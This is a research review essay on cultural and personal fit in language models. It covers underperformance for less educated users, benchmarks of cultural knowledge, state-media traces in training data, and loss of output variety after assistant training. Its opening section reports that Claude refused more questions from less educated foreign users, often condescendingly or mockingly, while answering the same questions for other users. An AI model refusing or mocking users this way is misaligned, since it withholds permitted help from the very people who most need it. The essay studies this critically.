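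A true fact about the user can also make an answer worse. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2026) tested whether models still answered multiple-choice questions correctly when a short first-person biography came before them. The biographies differed in education, country and command of English. One comparison used pairs of biographies with the same hobbies and interests but different levels of education. The table shows the percentage of school-level science questions that each model answered correctly.

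| Biography | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 88.7 | 95.6 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 67.4 | 94.1 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 77.0 | 94.8 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 74.3 | 91.7 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 66.0 | 69.3 |

Claude's score fell 26 points with the less educated Iranian's biography but less than one point with the highly educated Iranian's. GPT-4's score barely changed with these biographies, though with another set it fell two or three points for less educated people from all three countries tested. Llama did badly with every biography in the table, including the highly educated American's. But it did as well as usual with biographies adapted from those of real PhD students, so a biography's wording can matter as well as the traits it describes.

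Across both of the study's question sets, Claude declined to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. Its refusals to less educated users were condescending or mocking 43.74% of the time. Claude often answered the same questions correctly for other users, so the refusals were not due to a lack of knowledge.

Some of the mocking replies crudely imitated dialect. Claude may have been playing the person in the biography, since the prompt was a first-person description followed directly by a question. Many of the biographies were also caricatures, because the researchers had asked GPT-4 to describe someone "very uneducated". All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Still, the experiment shows that background information can change how much help a model gives as well as how it tailors the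 answer.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues cite *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) as evidence that models generally do worse in personalised settings. In that study, 800 real users pasted the same 13 prompts into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts. Only four of the prompts came from benchmarks with correct answers, and the researchers had chosen those four because models already answered them inconsistently. The evidence of lower scores comes from a separate test with ten simulated users, in which Gemini 2.0 Flash always got fewer of 514 questions right than it did without any user information.

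The real accounts mainly made answers more varied. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla 93% of the time without user information and 35% of the time in people's accounts. The more varied recommendations may have suited people better, but Wang and colleagues didn't ask them whether they did. The apps' hidden instructions could also explain some of the variety.

### Results from simulated users

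Studies with real users are expensive, so researchers often have a language model play the user, judge the answers, or both. In *Whose Personae?*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues reviewed 63 studies from 2023 to 2025 that used invented personas, and 44% of those studies were mainly about personalisation. Only 35% of the 63 discussed whether their personas were representative of real people, and 43% targeted no group more specific than the general population. In 60%, the interactions were unlikely to resemble how people use a chat model.

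A good result in such a study may show only that a model can follow a description. If the persona is a vegan who likes short answers, the model is given that description and a second model checks the answer against it. Real people have preferences that no description mentions, and they may not care much about the preferences that a description does mention.

Kirk and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. GPT-4o reproduced the overall ranking of the four models almost perfectly. But even when it was given a participant's real conversations, it picked that person's favourite only 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. Simulated users can therefore help show which model is most popular, but they are much worse at showing whether a model suits a particular person.

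Balepur and colleagues' research tool did well with simulated users, but 21 real researchers then found nine common kinds of fault that the automatic tests had missed, including profiles that overstated someone's expertise. Language models predicted the researchers' satisfaction no better than always guessing the most common answer. In *PersEvalBench* (2026), models used as judges often detected a fault in answers that ignored relevant history, but classified those answers as too personal when they weren't personal enough.

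Balepur and colleagues found that only two of 31 papers on personalisation at a leading language-technology conference in 2025 included studies of real end users. Positive results in this field therefore deserve some caution when the only evidence comes from simulated users.

### How people explain their own culture

None of these experiments focused on culture. Cohere's *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026) reports a survey of 81 people from more than 22 countries. Cohere sells language models, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It recruited volunteers through social media and research communities, and half of them worked in technology or engineering. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about users in general, but the examples are informative.

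Among respondents whose main language wasn't English, 89.5% said they switched away from their main language when using AI, mostly because they expected better answers. Switching may well improve the answers, but it removes a clue to their background, so they have to describe their situation explicitly. One respondent in Egypt asked in English for the average cost of a wedding and got estimates that bore no relation to Egyptian prices. The question didn't mention Egypt, so the model seems to have lacked the user's location, which a stored profile or one clarifying question might have provided.

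Another respondent asked in Kajkavian, a dialect of north-western Croatia, whether the number eleven tram was running, but couldn't get an answer. English questions about a Toronto line worked, even when they used the line's local nicknames. Missing information about the user is a less likely cause here, because the dialect suggests where the person lives. The model may have had trouble with the dialect or known too little about the local trams.

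### Questions the model doesn't ask

Missing information about the user could explain a good part of the low ratings for culture in Prolific's pilot. Those ratings depended on how well people felt understood, and in the DeepMind trial, people felt considerably better known when the model had a memory or profile. But the trial gives little reason to expect more useful answers. A profile might therefore narrow the gap between the two ratings without improving the meal plan much.

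Models also tend to ask few questions. *PrefDisco* (2025) is a benchmark in which models start with no history of the user and have up to five turns to find out what the user wants. They asked an average of 1.42 questions and often missed the preferences that mattered. In 29.0% of cases, answers that models tried to personalise fit the user's preferences less well than generic ones. The benchmark scores answers against a rubric for each case, so real users might disagree with some of these results, but the number of questions doesn't depend on the scoring.

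Asking users more questions isn't always better. The researchers Balepur and colleagues surveyed disliked tools that made them explain their needs again for every request. They preferred to give the information once and choose from a list of suggested changes to each report. But a model planning a week of meals might need to ask only one question, so missing information doesn't fully explain why a plan is generic.

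A lack of facts about the user explains even less about a bland personality, since an assistant can be dry or blunt with a stranger. In the DeepMind trial, people found the chatbots equally friendly, kind and pleasant with or without user information. These ratings measure how likeable a chatbot is, so a more distinctive character could have gone undetected.

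## What the training text contains and what models know about cultures

Mentioning Gujarat would have helped the woman in New Jersey only if the model had learned something about Gujarati cooking. According to the training-data explanation, models have learned too little about many cultures. The argument has three steps. First, people in some cultures write less online, or outsiders write much of the text about them. Second, models learn less about these cultures as a result. Third, the models' answers then suit people from these cultures less well. Any of these steps could fail. Even a tiny share of an enormous collection may be enough to learn from, and a model may have learned a custom without applying it in its answers.

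### Languages and countries in web text

On 15 August 2026, 49.5% of websites were in English, 6.0% in Spanish and 5.9% in German, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*. The English share was 49.2% a year earlier, so it isn't noticeably falling.

Many training collections start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated analysis, lists each language's share of the pages in crawl 2026-34. Gujarati, with about 65 million native speakers, has 0.0127% of the pages, and Amharic, with about 35 million, has 0.0046%. A small share can still be a lot of text. An earlier crawl, 2025-13, covered about 2.7 billion pages by Common Crawl's count, and Gujarati's 0.0127% share of that would be roughly 350,000 pages.

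Developers then filter the archive. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) gives the sizes of two widely available filtered collections. English FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from crawls up to mid-2025. FineWeb-2, which covers other languages up to mid-2024, has over 3 trillion words in 1,868 combinations of language and script. Although the units differ, English probably has more text than all the other languages together.

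*Aligning AI with Culture*, published in Communications of the ACM, puts Indian languages at about 0.01% of the training data of large mainstream models. That figure is probably too low unless developers discard nearly all their Indian-language text, because Gujarati alone makes up a larger share of the unfiltered archive.

A page's country is harder to identify than its language, because 55% of the addresses in crawl 2025-13 were on general domains such as .com, which don't indicate a country. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) used server locations for an older collection, C4, and found 51.3% of its English pages in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the US, and Nigeria 0.03%. But a server may be in a different country from the publisher, as when a Nigerian newspaper rents one in Virginia. *AboutMe* (2024) instead looked for place names in English-language websites'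 self-descriptions. This identified a country for 63.2% of the sites, and India was the third most common, after the US and Britain. Indians therefore write a good deal of the English text that models learn from, even though very little of the training text is in Indian languages.

The claim that outsiders write much of the text about some cultures has less evidence behind it. In the Communications of the ACM article, Fabro Steibel, who directs a technology institute in Rio de Janeiro, suggests that a model will present Senegal through the French language and colonial history. This is plausible, but the article includes no count of who wrote the available text about Senegal.

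### Tests of everyday knowledge

BLEnD, a test from 2024, covers everyday life in different places. Native speakers wrote questions about food, sport, family, work, education and holidays, such as what time people in a region usually have dinner. At least five people from each place then answered from their own experience, without search engines or language models. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended the test to 33 language-place combinations and ran a competition on it. They mostly translated or adapted the existing questions, so a custom that matters only in Morocco may never come up.

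In one format of the test, the model writes a short answer that has to match one local people gave. In the other, it chooses from four answers, each typical of a different country. The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, got right for some of the new places.

| Place | Short answer in the local language | Short answer in English | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
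| France | 78.6 | 67.4 | 97.4 |
| Japan | 66.4 | 54.0 | 89.0 |
| Egypt | 64.6 | 58.2 | 94.3 |
| Bulgaria | 60.2 | 57.0 | 99.2 |
| Basque Country | 46.0 | 53.6 | 93.2 |
| Ireland | 41.0 | 60.0 | 91.1 |
| Morocco | 31.2 | 43.4 | 84.9 |

Across all the new places, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers. The multiple-choice score probably overstates its knowledge, because a model can reject a Swedish breakfast as an answer about Morocco without knowing what Moroccans eat. The short-answer score probably understates it, because the scoring relies on matching words. When one team had people check its system's Persian answers, they rated them 18 percentage points higher than the automatic scorer did.

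On multiple-choice questions, the gap between countries is now small and no longer closely follows the amount of text. GPT-4.1 did better on Ecuador (99.2%) than on Australia (90.3%). The winning system, in which several copies of GPT-5-mini debated the harder questions, averaged 94.8% on the new places and raised the score for Morocco to 91.5%. Short answers have not improved in the same way. The top team gave the newer GPT-5.2 retrieved passages about each region, and its average was also 59.5%. Some systems got perfect scores on the older questions about China, but Ousidhoum and colleagues suspect that newer models had trained on the 2024 test.

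Part of Ireland's low short-answer score comes from the language itself, since GPT-4.1 did 19 points better in English than in Irish. *The Masked Advantage* estimates the size of this effect with a model in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the test-taker's ability $\theta$ and the question's difficulty $b$:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

For Telugu and Nepali, switching from English to the local language lowered models' ability by an average of 1.22 on general questions, but by only 0.27 on questions about the region. If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance would fall to 23% on a general question and 43% on a regional one. The general loss was smaller for languages with more resources (a correlation of 0.84), which is good evidence that models learn a language better from more text. However, comparing two languages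 can't show how much a model knows in total. It might know very few Nepali customs and still recall them more easily in Nepali.

Models also have gaps in their knowledge of cultures with plenty of text. Mosolova and Seddah (2026), in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*, gave 30 open models quiz questions written for people. All 30 gave the correct diameter of a golden sphere in the Indian town of Auroville, but only four correctly identified what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, gets from a market trader. The models were strong on history and geography and much weaker on celebrities, music, films and news. On weak topics, they did about equally badly on easy and hard questions, whereas people's scores fell gradually as questions got harder. If Americans think of songs and television as part of their background, a similar weakness could have lowered some of the pilot's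 culture ratings, although the quiz tested smaller models than most in the pilot.

Researchers know least about the countries that probably have the least text. *AtlasNLP* (2026) counted the datasets that language researchers have built and found that 121 of 197 countries had ten or fewer, including 39 that had none. CulturalBench, a test people wrote by probing models for weak spots, can't reveal much about a country it has no questions about.

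### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Models do much worse when asked how societies differ in everyday norms. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people from 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 behaviours, such as kissing or reading a newspaper, were in each of ten situations. Four leading models had to predict each society's average rating for each combination of behaviour and situation.

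To do this well, a model needs to know how much societies differ and which ones are stricter. The second column of the table compares the spread of the model's estimates across societies with the real spread, and a value of 1 means they match. The third shows how closely the estimates followed the real differences.

| Model | Spread ($k$) | Correlation ($r$) | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.98 |
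| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.91 |

The last column is a rough calculation from the other two. Imagine a forecaster who knows the worldwide average for each scenario and predicts it for every society. If a model also gets that average right, its squared error relative to this forecaster's is

$$1 + k^2 - 2kr$$

A value of 1 means that the model's adjustments for individual societies didn't help. The survey's sampling error makes the models look somewhat worse than they are, but correcting for it raises the correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40.

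Eriksson and colleagues emphasise that the models make societies look too similar, and say their analysis can't separate missing knowledge from poor elicitation or poor use of the rating scale. The formula suggests that the scale isn't the main problem. The error is lowest when $k$ equals $r$, so the models' estimates already vary more than their accuracy justifies. Exaggerating the differences between societies would increase the error unless the models also learned which societies differ.

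Changing the prompt helped only a little. Asking in the survey's language raised the correlations by 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia used the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries in either English or Arabic.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and did badly on ordinary behaviour such as talking. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about norms that involve vulgarity. A travel writer might warn visitors about kissing in public but is unlikely to mention where locals find it odd to read a newspaper. The models were more accurate about richer, more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's norms were.

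When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings were closest, or in one case second closest, to the ratings they produced for the United States. But among real people's ratings from the 90 societies, Americans' ranked only between 4th and 24th closest. The models' default is therefore closer to their simulated American ratings than to real ones, which may partly explain why American users don't always feel understood.

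### Knowing a custom and using it

Suppose a model answers 80% of direct questions about a country's customs correctly, but respects those customs in only 30% of open requests where they matter. Missing knowledge can explain at most 20 points of the 70-point shortfall, and the other 50 are a failure to use what the model knows. This assumes that none of the correct answers were guesses. On a test with four options, a model that knew 73% of the answers and guessed the rest would also score about 80%, because $0.73 + 0.27/4 \approx 0.80$. Missing knowledge could then explain up to 27 points, and failure to use existing knowledge the other 43.

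Few studies measure both with the same facts. Veselovsky and colleagues come close, because they asked the same questions with and without naming the country. The gap was smaller in larger models, falling from 35 points in the 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to 22 in the 27-billion one, and from 37 to 20 between small and large versions of Llama 3.1. But not every failure without a named country is a cultural mistake. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the questions about cities when it had no cultural context, which is reasonable if the question is which city is more likely "here".

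Mor-Lan, Goldman and colleagues (2026), in *Location Not Found*, looked at how this happens in free answers. They asked 32 models 44 questions in 12 languages without naming a country, for example what the emergency phone number is. In languages other than English, 50% of the answers included the one that is correct for the United States. Coincidence would account for 26%, since some countries share American answers. (Indonesia's drinking age is also 21.)

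Those answers were often only partly wrong. In 17.5% of responses, the model gave the correct local answer but unnecessarily added the American one. In another 8.7%, it gave an answer that is correct in the US and in some of the countries where the language is spoken, such as answering a question in Spanish with 911, which is the emergency number in Mexico but not in Spain. Only 6.5% replaced the local answer altogether, as when a model answered a question in French about "the constitution" with the date of the American one. Naming the country didn't completely remove the problem. More accurate models had a larger share of American answers among their remaining errors. Models may have made some of these errors because they didn't know the local fact and fell back on the American one.

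A correct response doesn't prove that a model knows the custom, either. *CultureForest* (2026) counts a norm as known only if the model calls it true and calls its opposite false. Models still judged some situations correctly when they failed this check, apparently by using general social sense. Models also don't always hold to norms they know. *The Culture Within* (2026) gave models statements that contradicted a country's real norms. They usually accepted these statements when they didn't know the norm, and sometimes even when they did. A classifier could predict far better than chance which known norms a model would hold to, so knowing a norm and holding to it are at least partly separate.

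Some tests of use also contain questions that are hard to answer. In NormAd, models judge whether behaviour in a social situation is acceptable, sometimes with only the country as context. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) let models answer that no norm applied. Given only the country, the small model Mistral-7B chose that answer for 91% of the questions whose correct answer was yes or no, and Qwen3.5-9B did so for 75%. Missing knowledge is therefore not the only cause of the low scores on this version of NormAd.

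Models can also apply a custom too strictly. In *Whose Norms?* (2026), people often thought personal preference could override a cultural norm in everyday cases, while models treated the norm as binding. For example, most people might see no problem if two cousins skipped a family ritual because they both wanted a quiet evening at home. A model might tell them to attend, and more knowledge of the ritual wouldn't correct that advice.

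### State media in the training text

The differences described so far mostly show correlations between the amount of text about a place and how well models do on it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026, *Nature*) tested the effect of text directly by adding some. Its six studies trace how Chinese government messages get from newspapers into models' answers.

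The first study searched CulturaX, an open training collection, for long passages that overlapped with news the Chinese state had scripted or selected. It found matches in 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so developers couldn't remove most of them by blocking those sites. The second study found that commercial models could complete between 3% and almost 10% of distinctive state-media phrases when given the first half, which suggests that the models had trained on those phrases.

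In the third study, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B, an open model trained on little Chinese text, using one of three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the government, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web text. They then gave each version the same kind of assistant training in English. When asked in Chinese about China's politics, the version trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave answers more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. The other two sets had smaller effects.

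The final versions had trained on 64,000 documents. The original model and the one trained on web text answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. Because the researchers chose the text, this is much stronger evidence of cause than a comparison between countries. The effect may be smaller in commercial models, since a little Chinese text could matter more to a model that had trained on hardly any.

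The remaining studies looked for the same pattern in commercial models. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions asked in Chinese and English, with the answers translated to hide the original language. They rated the answer from Chinese as more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about half for questions on other subjects. The pattern also appeared with questions from real users. Across 37 countries that are each home to most speakers of their language, models' answers in the local language tended to be more favourable to the government where the press was less free. This last result is a correlation, and companies' assistant training could also differ between languages.

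State media from other countries is in the training text too. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* extracted 118 million state-media articles from the two FineWeb collections.

A model can therefore train on plenty of text about a country and still learn a distorted version of it. A different prompt can sometimes correct this. GPT-3.5 gave a less favourable answer when the question was in English, so the Chinese text hadn't erased what it had learned from other sources. But someone who reads only Chinese may never see that answer.

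### Whether millions of authors average into no one

The main objection to Stanford HAI's account of "language from nobody" is that a base model can continue text in many voices and so has no average one. The mathematics of pretraining supports this many-voices view. A model that predicts text perfectly gives each possible next word the probability

$$P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}) = \sum_{a} P(a \mid \text{text})\, P(\text{next} \mid \text{text}, a)$$

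where $a$ stands for a kind of author. This averages probabilities, which is very different from averaging opinions or styles. If half of a film's reviewers call it a masterpiece and half call it rubbish, the best prediction gives each word a probability of one half. A model that always predicted "decent" would do badly.

The first term inside the sum explains how a small clue can change the voice. Imagine that Hondurans wrote 1% of a model's Spanish text, and that "baleada", a Honduran dish, is 200 times as common in their writing as in other Spanish text. Before the word appears, the chance that the author is Honduran is 1%. Afterwards it is

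$$\frac{0.01 \times 200}{0.01 \times 200 + 0.99 \times 1} \approx 67\%$$

The numbers are invented, but this would explain why Veselovsky and colleagues could greatly shrink the gap between explicit and implicit questions with a single local word.

*Location Not Found* has some evidence for this view. When a question didn't say which country it was about, base models tended to commit to one place, and Mor-Lan and colleagues describe them as "local simulators". Chat versions of the same models listed several places. Across the models they tested, countries with larger populations appeared more often than their share of the correct answers, while Honduras, Bolivia and Nicaragua appeared less often. We would expect this if the model's guess about the author depends partly on how many people write in the language. Population explained only 41% of the variation, though.

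The averaging claim is partly right. When a prompt gives no clue about the author, software that always picks the most likely next word will produce the most common phrasing and lose unusual voices. If it instead picks words at random according to their probabilities, the voice may change from one conversation to the next. Either way, the user sees no recognisable personality.

The many-voices view is limited because a model can only learn how a kind of author writes if it has seen enough of their text or can work it out from similar authors. It will have read many sarcastic film reviewers but perhaps very few Gujarati grandmothers in New Jersey. PsychAdapter, which the Stanford HAI article describes, can set precise levels of several traits at once, and experts judged that its text fitted the intended personality 87% of the time. It learned to do so from about 1.2 million extra tweets and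 blog posts labelled with personality scores, so its success doesn't show whether the original model already contained such fine distinctions.

### Failures that come from the data

The clearest limit is that models have a weak command of languages with little training text. The less text a language has, the worse they do, even on questions that have nothing to do with culture. Rewording a request in Irish will not improve the model's Irish, though a user can get around the problem by writing in English, as many of Cohere's respondents did.

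Training text probably also limits what models know about everyday norms, because people rarely write them down. The models' estimates stayed poor across three versions of the question and a change of language, although another prompt may still work better. Knowledge of very local facts, such as which trams are running in a Croatian city, is probably limited in the same way.

Supplying facts to a model can help show whether it lacked them. One team in the BLEnD competition found that retrieved passages improved answers about Japan and Ethiopia but sometimes made answers about Britain and the US worse. The questions already named the country, so the passages must have provided more than the user's location. This suggests that the model lacked some facts about Japan and Ethiopia, or at least couldn't recall them without help.

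Distorted text limits what a model knows about a country only when the training data contains nothing better. That is more likely for a small country with a controlled press and few foreigners writing about it than for China.

These limits don't explain the results from the pilot's American participants well, except perhaps for those from small communities or those who wanted to talk about very recent television. They explain the low ratings for personality even less well. The internet has many funny, blunt and eccentric writers, so if a chat model sounds like none of them by default, the more likely causes are a prompt that doesn't call for a particular voice and the training that turned the base model into an assistant.

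## Models before and after they are trained as assistants

A base model and the chat model made from it share the same pretraining text, so a real difference between them must come from assistant training. Suppose a base model can convincingly continue a sarcastic restaurant critic's column, but the chat model turns every request for sarcasm into gentle teasing. The pretraining text must have included sarcasm, because the base model learned it there. If neither model can write convincing sarcasm under any prompt, the base model probably never learned it.

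OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish base versions of the models in Prolific's pilot, so most of the evidence comes from open models such as Llama and Qwen. The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI are especially useful because the institute also publishes versions from partway through assistant training.

### Why a fair comparison is difficult

If a researcher asks "What traditional dances exist?", a chat model will answer, but a base model may continue with more questions, as if the text were a school worksheet. Researchers usually avoid this by giving the base model a few answered questions, followed by the one they want it to answer. These examples can influence what the base model writes, while the chat model normally gets a prompt without them.

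*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compares how base and chat models respond to a stated opinion. The researchers couldn't use their usual wording, "I believe the answer is", with base models, because only through assistant training does a model learn that "I" refers to the user and "you" to the model.

A base model that misunderstands the task can also look more balanced than it is. Random answers on a scale from 1 to 4 average 2.5, which looks neutral, and have a standard deviation of about 1.12. If people's answers had a standard deviation of 0.9, the base model's answers would seem 24% more varied than people's, even though they reflected nothing about people. Variety in a base model's answers is therefore good evidence only if the answers also make sense.

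### A preference for Japan

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) studied which country a model chooses when the question leaves the choice open. They wrote 1,320 questions on subjects from food to politics, such as "What values shape family life in region/place?", and told the model to be brief and choose the place itself. They translated the questions into 23 other languages and tested eight chat models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3.2. Another model then listed the countries each answer mentioned.

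The models mostly chose a country where people speak the language of the question. The share ranged from 43% for Cohere's Command R to 78% for GPT-4o-mini. Among other countries, Japan was the most common choice for five of the eight models and the United States for two, and the two tied for Gemini 2.5 Flash. In English, 27% of answers mentioned Japan and 19% the United States.

To find out where this comes from, the researchers compared eight open base models with their chat versions, in English only. Mentions of Japan and the United States combined averaged 447 for the base models and 684 for the chat versions. The chat versions named more countries overall (149, compared with 116), but in seven of the eight pairs they spread their answers less evenly among them. Assistant training therefore seems to have changed which countries the models choose by default without removing their ability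 to talk about others.

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that assistant training strengthens models' tendency to default to Japan and the United States. Their counts support this much better for Japan. Mentions of Japan rose in all eight pairs of base and chat models, from an average of 148 to 341. Mentions of the United States rose in four pairs and fell in four, and the average rose only from 299 to 343. Even that rise may mean little, because the base models left an average of 243 questions unanswered and the chat models only 13. In the three Qwen models, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentions of the United States fell and mentions of China rose, from 32 to 310 in the smallest model. Which country a model defaults to therefore seems to depend on what its developer's assistant training contains.

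The OLMo models show when the change happens. The table, calculated from the study's counts, gives the percentage of answered questions in which each version mentioned Japan or the United States. "Examples" means after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and "final" means after all assistant training.

| Model | Japan: base | Japan: examples | Japan: final | US: base | US: examples | US: final |
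|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 5 | 12 | 13 | 8 | 49 | 45 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 5 | 28 | 17 | 19 | 30 | 29 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 5 | 32 | 37 | 26 | 17 | 13 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 5 | 37 | 34 | 26 | 17 | 26 |

In all four models, mentions of Japan changed most during training on example answers, before any training on preferences. The base version of OLMo 3 answered only about half of the questions, so its figures are less certain. Different prompts don't seem to be the main cause of the change, because three OLMo chat models still tended to mention Japan and the United States most when given the same question-and-answer prompt as the base models.

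It is unclear why the models favored Japan in particular. Japan was less prominent in answers about politics and history, so the models may be using it as a stock example of an interesting culture. The focus on Japan differs from the World Values Survey results, in which models' default answers were closest to those of Protestant Europe and the English-speaking countries. A model's "default culture" evidently depends on whether the prompt calls for an opinion or an example.

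The study doesn't measure how well a model understands anyone's culture, because its questions have no right answers. It also shows that pretraining still influences the chat models. Across the 24 languages, they mentioned more countries in languages that make up a larger share of web text, with a rank correlation of 0.84.

### How much variety each stage removes

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed OLMo 3 7B through several versions of assistant training. They had each version write 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks, including summaries, maths problems and short stories, and measured how much the answers to each prompt differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

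| Version | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

Think was trained on long worked solutions written by only two other models. Instruct started from Think's first training stage and was then trained on answers from a wider range of sources, which restored some of the lost variety. Since the two versions went through the same kinds of training, the difference in variety probably comes from the training examples. RL-Zero, which was trained without example answers or preference training, kept nearly all of the base model's variety.

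Some of the lost variety was just wrong answers, whose elimination accounted for more than half of the reduction on a set of short programming tasks. On a test of following detailed instructions, however, 83% of the reduction remained when the researchers counted only correct answers.

The results for stories are closer to what people mean by personality. The number of distinct stories among the 16 fell from about 6.9 to 2.6. But the judge, GPT-4.1-mini, chose the chat models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time, though it is a chat model itself and may be biased toward stories like theirs. The chat models also used more varied wording than the base model, even though their stories were more alike in meaning. A user comparing two of them might notice the different sentences before the similar plots.

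The variety fell most on questions where people reasonably disagree. Think lost 78% of its variety on prompts from PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes contested subjects. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that answers from two models can't represent the range of perspectives such questions need.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) found a similar drop in a survey experiment. Ziaei gave models short descriptions of real World Values Survey respondents in 12 countries and asked the models to predict each person's answers. The descriptions included religion, trust in others and general values. Ziaei divided the standard deviation of the predictions by that of the real answers, so a ratio of 1 means the predictions varied as much as the real answers did.

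| Version of Llama 3.1 70B | Exact matches | Spread compared with people | Distance from real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 0.52 |
| Tulu 3, after example answers | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Tulu 3, after preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Tulu 3, final | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Meta's own chat version | 50.7% | 0.71 | 0.60 |

Training on example answers halved the spread and barely improved accuracy. The base model's ratio of 1.22 could partly be noise, but noise alone wouldn't give it about as many exact matches as the chat versions, or the smallest distance from the real distribution. A lack of information about the user can't explain the narrower spread, because every version received the same descriptions.

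None of these models predicted individuals' answers well. Always choosing the most common answer to each question would have been correct 52.6% of the time. The base model was therefore better at reproducing the range of opinion in a country than at predicting each person's opinions.

The evidence that most of the loss occurs during training on example answers is also narrow, because all three studies of separate stages rely on the methods of one developer, the Allen Institute for AI, which made both Tulu 3 and OLMo. Meta's version of the base model used for Tulu 3 kept more of the spread.

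### Why training on preferences favours typical answers

A loss of variety doesn't by itself explain a bland personality. An assistant with a strong character would also be less varied than a base model, because it would sound like the same person every time. We also need to know why training produces a plain voice rather than a wry or eccentric one.

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the people who compare answers, because they favour typical text even when it isn't better. Psychologists have found that people tend to prefer what is familiar, and the paper reports the same bias in the preference data that developers use.

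The RLHF formula from the start shows how this bias would grow in training. Many researchers write it with $\beta$ as the strength of the penalty for drifting from the base model, so that $\beta$ divides the score instead of multiplying it:

$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose that several answers are equally good, but raters give higher scores to those the base model was more likely to write. If the score is $r = \alpha \log \pi_{\text{base}}$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias, the formula becomes

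$$\pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, training raises every probability to the third power and then rescales them to add up to 1. For example, if two answers start with probabilities of 60% and 40%, their cubes are 0.216 and 0.064, so after training the probabilities are 77% and 23%.

Distinctive voices lose more probability than this example suggests, because there are many ways to be distinctive. Imagine that a base model writes a meal plan in a plain voice 40% of the time and in each of six unusual voices 10% of the time, so most of its meal plans have some character. After cubing, the plain voice has a probability of 91% and each unusual voice about 1.4%, even if no rater dislikes the unusual ones.

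This account is plausible, but it can't directly explain the results from OLMo and Tulu, where most of the loss came before training on preferences. Supervised fine-tuning uses no scores, but the model still picks up any lack of variety in the example answers. Chat models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, wrote many of the examples for OLMo 3. Raters' preference for typical text may therefore have reached OLMo through models that had already been trained on people's preferences, though none of these studies tested that.

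### Whether a prompt can bring the variety back

In theory, unusual voices still have a small chance of appearing after the probabilities are cubed, and their order of likelihood is unchanged. *Verbalized Sampling* is named after a prompt that tries to recover these voices by asking for several possible answers, each with its probability, instead of one. VentureBeat's account of the research describes the bias as suppressing the model's knowledge without erasing it.

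*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a chat model can often state roughly how a population's answers to a question would be distributed. But when researchers ask the model many times for one person's answer, the collected answers don't match the distribution it described. The paper attributes this elicitation gap to assistant training.

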